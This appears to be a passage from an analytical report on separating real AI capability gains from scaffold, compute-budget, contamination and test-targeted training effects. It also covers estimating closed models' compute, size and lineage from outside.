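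Smaller scaffold effects are common. *Every Eval Ever* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% on CocoaBench in both OpenAI's Codex and a scaffold called OpenClaw, but 36.6% in Cocoa Agent. On MBABench 2.0, which asks agents to build financial models in spreadsheets, Snorkel AI lists OpenAI's Astra at 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.9% in Claude Code, so Astra's score is either double Claude's or equal to it, depending on the scaffold. But the benchmark has 101 tasks, so the gap between Astra's two scores is eight tasks, which is less than two standard errors if the scores are independent.

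The best scaffold also depends on the model. When Kapoor and colleagues compared two scaffolds for browsing the web, Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct. Testing every model in the same scaffold may therefore still favour one developer.

A developer's own scaffold does not always help. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete half the time. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) found that neither tool seemed to outperform METR's default scaffolds, at least for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. One of those defaults is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Yet Opus 4.5 gained a lot from Claude Code on CORE-Bench, so an outsider can't subtract a scaffold effect measured on one benchmark from a gain on another.

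Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how well agent benchmarks rank the underlying models. Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1. For a benchmark with t tasks and s scaffolds, it is

**reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(t × s))**

M is the variance in results from lasting differences between models. T is the variance that arises because particular models suit particular tasks, S is the variance that arises because particular models suit particular scaffolds, and E is the remaining variance. Adding tasks shrinks the terms with T and E but not S/s, where s is the number of scaffolds, so only adding scaffolds can reduce that term.

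On the nine HAL benchmarks, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking models. On one web benchmark, unlimited extra tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, but they suggest that someone trying to attribute a gain to training should usually test another scaffold before adding more tasks.

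A full swap is expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight HAL benchmarks at about $800. At that rate, testing four agents once would cost about $3,200.

### Equal cost or maximum effort

Developers usually want to show the best score a model can reach, so they often let it reason at length and use a lot of compute. If the new model uses five times as much compute on the benchmark as the old one, that may explain part of its gain. A fairer test gives both models the same compute limit, or runs each at several effort settings and compares their curves of score against compute.

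A Snorkel AI leaderboard for a benchmark of code quality shows how much this can change the result. The benchmark has 196 checkpoints, spread over 36 programming problems. By its strictest measure, OpenAI's models scored:

| Model and effort | Checkpoints solved | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | $3.84 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | $3.87 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | $1.33 |

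At the highest effort listed, Astra, the newer model, scores 2 points higher than Sol for about the same cost. That difference is only four checkpoints and could easily be due to chance, and Sol is slightly ahead on the leaderboard's two more lenient measures. At medium effort, Astra matches Sol's strict score at about a third of the cost. Most of the visible improvement is therefore in cost, which a comparison of top scores would miss. Some of that improvement may not come from the model, because the three runs used three different versions of Codex.

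A higher reasoning effort setting does not reliably produce a higher score. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher settings in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the higher setting gave an equal or lower score in 21 of them. An outsider therefore can't correct for a difference in effort by subtracting a standard amount.

Costs need checking as well. Liu found that HAL had counted some model calls twice, exactly doubling the reported cost in 70 of 134 runs. On CORE-Bench Hard, HAL lists a cost of $169 for Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent and $87 with Claude Code. If the CORE-Agent cost was doubled, the true figure was about $85, and the apparent saving from using Claude Code disappears.

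Comparing models at equal spending can give different results from comparing them at equal token use. In HAL's results, Claude Opus 4.1 was among the most efficient models on three of eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues counted tokens, but on only one when they counted dollars. Dollars are the better measure for a buyer but a poor measure of technical progress, because prices change while the model stays the same. OpenAI, for example, has cut the price of o3 by 80% since release. Price changes don't affect token counts, but a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model.

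Equal budgets can also mislead, because a limit that suits the old model will hide any part of the gain that needs both the new RL and long reasoning. If the old model's score barely moves when it also gets the large budget, the larger budget alone does not explain the difference.

Tight limits can also affect how fast progress appears. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML V2, which allows five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. We would expect this result if tools and test-time compute had produced much of the acceleration on the other three measures. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on such restricted settings, and cautions that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

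For the capability chart that Kaplan published in December 2026, Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in public ones, according to 机器之心's Chinese technology report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A Claude model's lead on the chart could therefore come partly from the setup. Comparing one Claude model with the next avoids the difference between companies, but Anthropic's best configuration may also have improved between releases. Running an older Claude model in the newest configuration would show how much of the rise in scores came from the setup.

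## Separating general ability from training aimed at the test

Two scores measured under identical conditions can still mislead, because training can raise a model's score on one test without making the model much better at anything else. GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021, makes a convenient example. One problem asks how many pages James writes in a year if he sends a three-page letter to two friends twice a week. A new model might do better on it for any of four reasons:

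- Its training data contained the problem and the answer, 624.
- Its training data contained the same problem in other words, perhaps about Maria and her twice-weekly reports.
- It had practised on thousands of other school word problems.
- It had become better at reading and reasoning in general.

These explanations differ in where else the score should rise:

| What changed | The original test | A new test of the same kind | Different tests of the same ability |
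|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | Rises | Little change | Little change |
| Paraphrased questions | Rises | Often rises | Usually little change |
| Practice on similar tasks | Rises | Rises | Varies |
| Broad improvement | Rises | Rises | Rises |

### Why legitimate practice misleads

Leaks and paraphrases of test questions make a score a poor measure of ability, but a model that has practised on school problems really can solve new ones. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) say in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that such practice is not malpractice, and they give examples from published technical reports. The makers of Qwen put instructions and answers into the pretraining data, and the makers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 by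 checking the effect on benchmark scores.

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks for agents with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for copies and close paraphrases. The benchmarks include three versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests how well agents work at a computer's command line. A check like this can rule out leaked test items, but training on command-line tasks is still practice for Terminal-Bench.

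Outsiders can mistake gains from practice for some other kind of progress. If a developer adopts a new architecture and also trains on a large set of practice problems, an outsider who compares scores at equal compute will credit the architecture with points that the old model could have gained from the same practice.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much this matters. They took 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, estimated the pretraining compute of each, and fitted

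**score = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN**

Here r is the score from random guessing, C is pretraining compute, c is the point on the log scale where scores start to rise above guessing, and α is how fast they rise after that. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. This lead was about 7 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K.

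Then they trained every model on the same data: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and θ became small and statistically indistinguishable from zero on both tests. The researchers also plotted the best score achieved at each amount of compute, with and without the newer models. After the shared training, the area between the two curves was about a sixth of its original size.

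Fine-tuning on 600,000 maths problems teaches a model some maths, so it could erase real differences between models along with differences in practice. The result shows that practice is enough to close the gap, but not that practice opened it. The evidence for MMLU is better because it involves no fine-tuning. Two other multiple-choice tests, ARC and HellaSwag, normally take the model's answer to be the option it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Scored that way, newer models had no clear lead. When the researchers listed the options in the prompt, as MMLU does, a large lead appeared. When they scored MMLU by the probability method, the newer models' lead on it disappeared. Leaked MMLU questions can't explain that pattern, and the newer models had mostly got better at the multiple-choice format.

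Equal practice needs suitable training data, and the choice of data affects the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small Qwen model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its MATH500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They propose RL on the benchmark's own questions instead. The model trains first on one question with its answer, then on the rest without answers, where it is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts.

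In published results, maths-trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led their base model by an average of 27 points. After every model had received this practice, the lead almost disappeared. DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept a consistent advantage, so distillation from a stronger model seems to have taught it something that a little practice does not. Qwen2.5-Math had probably seen many MATH500 problems, and practising on them might bring back memorised solutions. However, Wang and Heckel saw a similar pattern in Llama models, for which there is much less evidence of leaked test problems.

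All of this requires models that outsiders can train. For a closed model, they have to rely on tests that use only its answers.

### Writing a twin of the benchmark

If leaked questions raised a model's score, the score should fall on new questions of equal difficulty. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems meant to match GSM8K in difficulty. Human writers, working without AI help, saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. The researchers then discarded problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's.

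Tests with human annotators also checked how closely GSM1k matches GSM8K. When asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five, annotators were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, they solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems or 4.1 GSM8K problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier.

The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size. The best models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed almost no drop. Even the inflated scores mostly reflected real ability. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems.

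Leaks were probably only part of the cause. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. One model with a large drop, Math-Shepherd, assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its makers had trained it with synthetic data on how to solve such problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues suspect that this data revealed the correct chains of reasoning without including the questions themselves.

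If a twin benchmark is accidentally harder than the original, a lower score on it can wrongly suggest that a model was trained for the original. The best safeguard is to test models that are older than the original benchmark, since they should score the same on both if the two are equally hard. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) explains that this is difficult because developers withdraw old closed models, and the old models that remain are weak. For GSM1k, the researchers had only GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, and a model that fails most questions in both sets reveals little about which set is harder.

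Comparing scores on a benchmark and its twin cannot detect practice on school problems, because that practice helps on the twin as well. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* that paraphrased questions can also be missed. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish, for reworded equivalents of test questions. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of competition problems from CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the matching pairs.

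Next they split MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, into halves and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworked versions of the questions in one half. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on both halves, even though the model had not seen the other half's questions in any form. Testing the model on a similar benchmark with new questions would therefore not have revealed the problem.

In a more realistic trial, reworked questions made up only 5% of the fine-tuning data, and accuracy on the unseen half was still 10 to 11 points higher than for a model fine-tuned on clean data. This held for Olmo 3 and two Qwen models, although more than half of Olmo 3's gap came from the clean version getting worse during training. The effect also depends on the benchmark. Paraphrases of ZebraLogic's logic puzzles barely helped, while paraphrases of MBPP raised the score on a separate programming test, HumanEval, from 55% to 67%.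 In the MBPP case, it is hard to distinguish paraphrases from useful practice.

### Using questions newer than the model

Writing a new test that closely matches an existing benchmark takes a lot of work, so many testers instead use exams held after the model's training cutoff. Testers used the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad this way for Claude Mythos Preview.

If a new exam is harder than last year's, a model's lower score on it looks like proof that last year's questions leaked. Comparing the model's gains over its starting model on the two exams, rather than its scores, mostly avoids this problem. For example, DeepScaleR scored about 8 points higher than its starting model on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, so leaked 2024 questions can't explain much of its gain.

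New test questions sometimes resemble older ones. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) reports that the testing project MathArena found similar versions of several AIME 2025 problems online from before the contest. Practice on old contest problems also helps with the next contest. Similarly, *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) reports that familiarity from pretraining helped models forecast time series, such as demand or prices, even on data newer than every model tested. Mythos Preview's Olympiad score is therefore compatible with a great deal of practice on Olympiad problems.

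### Changing the words or the numbers

An easier check is to alter the existing questions. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned GSM8K problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers. All 25 models did worse when only the numbers changed, and the paper concluded that the models were not really reasoning.

Later work has weakened that conclusion. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-evaluated 20 open models and found that the drops were often statistically weak and came partly from biases in the dataset. Counting ten versions of one template as ten independent questions also makes a small drop look more certain than it is. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post that accounted for this, found that the 2024 results no longer describe frontier models.

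This method often raises false alarms because a model can be fragile without having seen the test. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, and unusual wording can confuse a weak model. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reworded maths problems while keeping the numbers and answers the same. Accuracy fell by 9 to 11% for smaller models and by less for stronger ones. Because larger models generally memorise more, leaks should have produced the opposite pattern, so fragility seems the better explanation.

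The method also misses real leaks. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) invented 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The right answer depended on an arbitrary fact that no model could work out from the question. Singh trained two copies of each model, one on the facts for half of the tasks and the other on the facts for the rest, and compared their accuracy on each task. Training on the fact raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and programming language. The advantage was still 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh reworded the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh changed the structure of the database or code.

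These altered tasks kept the same answer. Changing the numbers in a maths problem changes the answer, so a memorised answer no longer helps, though a memorised method still does. Anthropic found that its model did no worse on rewritten CharXiv questions, but this is reassuring only if the rewritten questions needed different answers.

### Asking the model to finish the question

A tester can also check for memorised text directly by giving the model the first part of a question and seeing whether it produces the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of the words in each question, completed 54.6% of MATH-500 exactly but almost none of the problems published after its training. The paper argues that test questions in the training data explain the strange finding that RL with random rewards improved Qwen models. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement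 Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found high completion rates for other Qwen2.5 models on older maths benchmarks, and low ones for Llama 3.

Anand checked how often the method goes wrong, using seven open models. Short endings are easy to guess. Under a lenient rule that accepts a close match, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct appeared to have memorized 31.5% of the problems with at most eight words left, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25. On AIME 2026, which no model could have seen, the models produced the exact ending 6.2% of the time when given 80% of the text, and never when given 60% or less. Many of those problems end with a stock request such as "Find m+n".

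Anand corrects for this by discarding problems that models from other families can also complete. This cut the share of MATH-500 problems counted for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6% to 11.4%, and reduced the share for the models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family to below 2%.

Even a careful version of the test can miss a leak. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that completed over half of MATH-500, yet the corrected test flagged only 1.6% of problems. Distillation may have removed the model's recall of the exact wording but not the benefit to its score. Anand considers this plausible but unproven.

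Finding leaked questions isn't enough to work out how many points they added. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy, 2026) flagged 13.8% of a sample of 513 MMLU questions as contaminated, but estimated that contamination raised scores by only 3 to 5.4 points, depending on the subject.

The evidence of an effect is more direct for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or the exact task description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and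 in its written reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the software's later release notes.

Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score on the benchmark had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). They account for that rise only if earlier models failed them, but leaks could produce a gain of that size.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its researchers had found fewer leaks there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

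These figures imply that models pass some tasks they should fail. The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks. OpenAI's agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken, leaving 531 others, so the model must have passed at least 56 of the tasks judged broken. About 30 of the 200 were easier to pass because their tests checked too little. For at least 26 others that the model passed, either the review was mistaken or the model guessed, inferred or remembered something the instructions left out. But 26 tasks are worth less than 4 points, so this minimum explains little of a 57-point rise, or of the 24 points that Mythos Preview gained on the same benchmark.

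### Comparing gains across many benchmarks

Most of these tests don't detect practice on the same kind of task, but such practice may show up in a model's profile, the pattern of its scores across many benchmarks. If a gain is large on benchmarks that developers care about and small on similar ones that they ignore, targeted training is a likely cause.

An outsider first needs to know how a model's scores normally relate to each other. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) used older models to predict a new model's scores from a few of its other scores. For eight models from early 2025, five known scores predicted the rest with a median error of 3.3 to 7.5 points, depending on the model. With ten known scores, the median error was 0.5 to 3.7 points. Half of the errors are larger than the median, so a score 5 points above the prediction is unremarkable, but one 20 points above it needs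 an explanation.

A single comparison can also help. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. Their own control for MuSR did not meet the last condition. Olmo 3's accuracy on it did not change, but the model was close to guessing, so a real improvement might not have been visible.

A narrow gain doesn't always mean that the developer trained for the test. Answers in mathematics and programming are easy to check, so RL could produce a real improvement across those subjects while leaving the model's other abilities unchanged. Conversely, a developer who trains for twenty benchmarks at once will produce gains that look broad. Epoch AI's newsletter post on software progress accepts that developers aim much of their data at the tasks they want models to do well, and that some models do better on benchmarks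 than in real use. But because models generalise to some extent, the post lowers its estimate of progress only slightly.

Epoch AI's study of acceleration shows how difficult a profile can be to interpret. Progress sped up on three of its four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of maths benchmarks. On these, reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On the fourth, WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted the whole period best. Epoch AI points out that the first three concentrate on programming and mathematics, which developers have explicitly targeted and computers can easily grade.

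This looks like targeting, but the choice of subject can't be the whole explanation, because WeirdML is also a programming test. Epoch AI's explanations were the shortage of early data and the limit of five attempts without tools. An outsider could test the second by running old and new models on WeirdML with tools and more attempts. If the new models then pulled further ahead, the restrictions were hiding an improvement that extends to unfamiliar problems. If they did not, it would be more likely that much of the acceleration elsewhere came from training aimed at those kinds of test.

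## Estimating compute, model size and model lineage from outside

If the checks on measurement and on training aimed at the test don't explain a gain, something in the model itself has probably improved, and the developer seldom says what. Outsiders can estimate each model's compute and size, and look for signs that the new model was built from an older one.

### Counting operations or counting chips

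Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI models, and its *Estimation* explains how it fills in the compute figures that developers leave out. When it knows the number of training tokens and the number of parameters active for each token, it multiplies the two numbers and then multiplies the result by 6. For example, the open model Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active for each token. Epoch AI lists its training compute as 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies about 36 trillion training tokens. Using all 235 billion parameters would overestimate the compute more than tenfold.

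For a closed model, both inputs are guesses. If each could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction and the errors are independent, their product could be wrong by a factor of about 4.7.

The second method starts from the hardware:

**compute = chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation**

Peak speed is the most operations per second that the manufacturer says a chip can perform. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip reaches in practice. It is usually between 30% and 50% in large training runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

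Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI described in 2020. OpenAI reported that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of one Nvidia V100 chip for 2,500 days. The calculation goes:

1. 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds = 2.16 × 10^8 seconds of chip time.
2. A V100's peak speed is 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second, which would give 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP at full speed.
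3. At 30% utilisation, the result is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

At 50% utilisation, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22. The peak speed is also an assumption, because it applies to 16-bit numbers and OpenAI did not state which format it used. Chips run faster on shorter numbers. Epoch AI thinks missing details of this kind could change the estimate for another model, MedBERT, by a factor of four.

Epoch AI labels its estimates by the width of their 90% ranges. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. If only utilisation is uncertain, the ImageGPT estimate can still be labelled "Confident", which would mean a range from 2.7 × 10^21 to 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP. If the number format is also uncertain, the label could drop to "Likely".

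Few developers report utilisation, and Epoch AI has estimates of it for only 22 models. Its *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* collects some early figures, from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA.

For most frontier models, outsiders don't know the number of chips or the training time. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP and xAI's Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26, and labels both figures speculative. The Grok 4 estimate is nearly eight times larger, but the uncertainty ranges are so wide that, assuming independent errors, there is still about a one-in-four chance that GPT-5 used more compute.

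A company's total spending doesn't narrow down the compute used to train a model much. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so at 40% utilisation, 25,000 of them would need 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the rent of an H100 at around $2 an hour, so that run would cost about $140 million. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. That would pay for about 70 such runs, but Anthropic also runs experiments and serves customers, and the total doesn't show how it divides the money.

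When almost nothing is known about a model's training, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute that would produce the new model's scores. These estimates are unsuitable for explaining a gain, because they are calculated from the scores that need explaining. If better data raised a model's scores, the method will overestimate its compute, and the extra compute will then appear to explain the gain. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how benchmark scores relate to compute, and its database records the estimation method so that users can filter them out.

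### Inferring size from price and speed

Claude Mythos Preview cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which Todd took as some evidence that it was about five times larger. One reason to expect price to rise with size is that a model with five times as many active parameters needs about five times as much computation per token.

But price also depends on:

- the developer's profit margin, and how much competition it faces
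- the cost of renting or buying chips
- the generation of chip and the number format
- how many users' requests each chip handles together
- how much text users typically send.

Estimating a model's size from its price can be misleading. Todd reports that the price of renting compute had fallen by about 30% a year, then rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. OpenAI also cut o3's price by 80%, which would suggest, if price tracked size, that o3 had shrunk to a fifth of its size.

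Even if Mythos Preview is five times larger, its training compute is uncertain. If Anthropic used the same number of training tokens as before, compute rose fivefold. If it increased the tokens in proportion to the parameters, as developers often do to get the most from a larger model, compute rose 25-fold.

Output speed also helps in estimating the number of active parameters, because the chips have to read them from memory to produce each token. Suppose a server can read 20 trillion bytes per second and the active parameters take up 200 billion bytes. It can then read them 100 times a second, which limits each user to about 100 tokens per second. An outsider who measures that speed and knows the hardware can work backward to the 200 billion bytes, but that could mean 100 billion parameters at two bytes each or 200 billion at one byte each. The developer may also be serving many users at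 once, which slows output for each of them, or using a small model to draft tokens that the large one checks in batches, which speeds up output.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) says that estimates based on price and speed are uncertain by a factor of two or more, and proposes measuring how much a model knows instead.

### Inferring size from memory

A model can't deduce the founding year of an obscure museum from other facts, so it has to store the year. Experiments suggest that models store roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model that can recall a larger number of obscure facts should therefore have more parameters.

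Li estimates the size of a closed model from its score on factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Some ask when an institution was founded. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one piece of evidence, such as a paper. Li wrote 1,400 questions and dropped 89 that turned out to be ambiguous or wrong. Among 93 open models of known size, scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, and Li uses this relationship to convert a closed model's score into a size estimate. When Li left out one open model at a time and predicted its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and the 90% range was a factor of 3.2 in either direction.

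This method has an advantage over ordinary benchmarks, on which newer small models often match older large ones. Li found that accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If factual recall per parameter had improved as fast as reasoning per parameter, the rise would have been about 1.3 points a month. A better training method can therefore raise a model's benchmark scores without making it look larger on Li's test.

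The test allows a rough check of Todd's inference. Li's main results don't include an estimate for Mythos Preview, but they do include one for Claude Fable 5, which had the same pretraining loss according to 机器之心. Li estimates about 3.5 trillion parameters for Fable 5 and 1.6 trillion for Opus 4.6, a ratio of 2.2. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the 90% range for that ratio is about 0.4 to 11, which includes both a fivefold increase and no increase.

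Post-training can also distort the estimates. Without reasoning, the estimate for Claude Opus falls from 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 538 billion in 4.7 and 236 billion in 4.8. Li attributes this mainly to later versions declining to answer more often, and treats the estimates for such models as lower bounds. Reasoning can raise the estimate instead. Turning it on increased DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy by 17.3 points, enough to make its estimated parameter count twelve times as large.

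*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from its recall of famous texts instead of obscure facts. It gave models fragments of 4 to 24 tokens from 37 works, such as *Alice in Wonderland* and the Bible, and tested whether they could supply the next word. Nearly every developer's corpus contains these works, so differences in training data should matter less. The method predicted size to within a factor of two for each of 19 open models that use all their parameters for every token.

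The size of mixture-of-experts models is harder to estimate. On 16 open models of this type, Nikolić's method gave only lower bounds. All were correct, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size, so no standard correction can turn a bound into an estimate. For closed models, the lower bounds include 433 billion parameters for Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-4.1.

The two methods can check each other. For Opus 4.6, Nikolić's bound is 27% of Li's central estimate, which is typical for this method. If Li's central estimate of 2.2 trillion parameters for GPT-4.1 were right, the bound would be only 5% of the true size, a lower share than for any of the 16 test models. If the true size were 677 billion, the bottom of Li's range, the bound would be 16% of it. GPT-4.1's true size is therefore more likely to be in the lower part of Li's range.

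Factual recall mostly reflects a model's total size. Among mixture-of-experts models, Li found that total parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 41% for active parameters. Training compute and much of the cost of running the model depend on the active parameters. If a developer doubled the total parameters without changing the active ones, the model would recall more facts, but the compute per training token would stay about the same.

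### Tracing a model's ancestry

A developer can build a new release on an old base model or pretrain a new base. If two releases share a base, their difference must come from later training, so it helps to know which releases share one.

The tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, is the easiest thing to check. An outsider can send the same text to both models and compare the token counts on the bill. A new tokenizer is good evidence of a new pretraining run, because the model has to learn what each token means. However, a developer can adapt an old model to a new tokenizer with enough extra training. An unchanged tokenizer proves little, since OpenAI used the same one for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, even though AI Futures Project estimated that GPT-4.5 was about five times as large.

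Outsiders can also ask a model about events from each month and plot its accuracy. Accuracy normally falls as the dates approach the end of the training data, partly because people keep writing about an event for years. If the developer later trains an old base model on newer text, accuracy may dip and then recover, and the dip shows where the original data ended.

On one such plot of OpenAI's models, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 dip on events from late 2023 and recover on those from early 2024, which suggests that they share a base model. GPT-5.2 has no such dip, so it probably came from a new pretraining run, but it does badly on events from mid-2024 to mid-2025. OpenAI may have had trouble adding the newer text, or the model may have learned about the events but respond as if they had not happened yet. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, has responded that it cannot be 2026 and that events from that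 year must be fictional.

Shared wrong answers can be better evidence that two models are related than shared right answers. Two unrelated models may both know when a museum opened, but they are unlikely to invent the same wrong year. Li's test of ancestry combines how often two models give the same wrong answer about rare facts with how much the facts they know overlap. It sorts pairs into those that share parameters, those that share a base model but differ in post-training, and those that the developer trained separately.

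Li's test places every step from GPT-5 to the later GPT-5 models in the last group. That contradicts the evidence from dated events, which suggests that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 share a base. Heavy post-training might change a model's guesses so much that it looks like a new model, or two pretraining runs on similar data might produce similar curves. Until OpenAI says which explanation is right, an outsider shouldn't rule out pretraining as a cause of the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

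Two other tests can help identify a model but can't estimate the size of an unknown one. Li describes a test by Gao and colleagues (2025) that checks whether two services run the same model by comparing their repeated answers to the same prompts. Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models gave a different distribution of answers from the one Meta's own parameters produce. LLMmap, another 2025 method, correctly identified more than 95% of the time which of 42 known model versions a service was running.

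Distillation is harder to detect. A method by Shi and colleagues (2025) needs the parameters of the student (the distilled model), so it doesn't work on closed models. Another method is based on which parts of a mixture-of-experts model respond to which inputs, since a student tends to inherit this pattern from its teacher. Its reported accuracy is over 94%, and it has a version for models that outsiders can only query. Looking for shared wrong answers, as Li does, could also help, but two models might pick up the same mistake from the same web page. Even a test that correctly detects distillation doesn't measure how many points the distillation added.

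### What Anthropic's disclosure changed

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that most Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, some much less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates had typically been too high, and credited algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities.

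The disclosure led Vladimir Nesov, in the reply to backslashN, to revise an earlier estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models:

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| **Active parameters** | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| **Training tokens per active parameter** | 120 | 60 |
| **Number format in training** | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| **Utilisation when serving users** | 60–70% | about 40% |
| **Training compute these imply** | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

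Both versions fit the price of Opus, because a smaller model that uses its chips less efficiently can cost as much to run as a larger one, so it was impossible to tell from the price which was right. Halving the tokens per parameter accounts for a factor of two in the fourfold drop, and none of the methods above measures that ratio. The smaller model size accounts for the other factor of two. Its effect is squared because, at a fixed ratio, fewer parameters also means fewer tokens.

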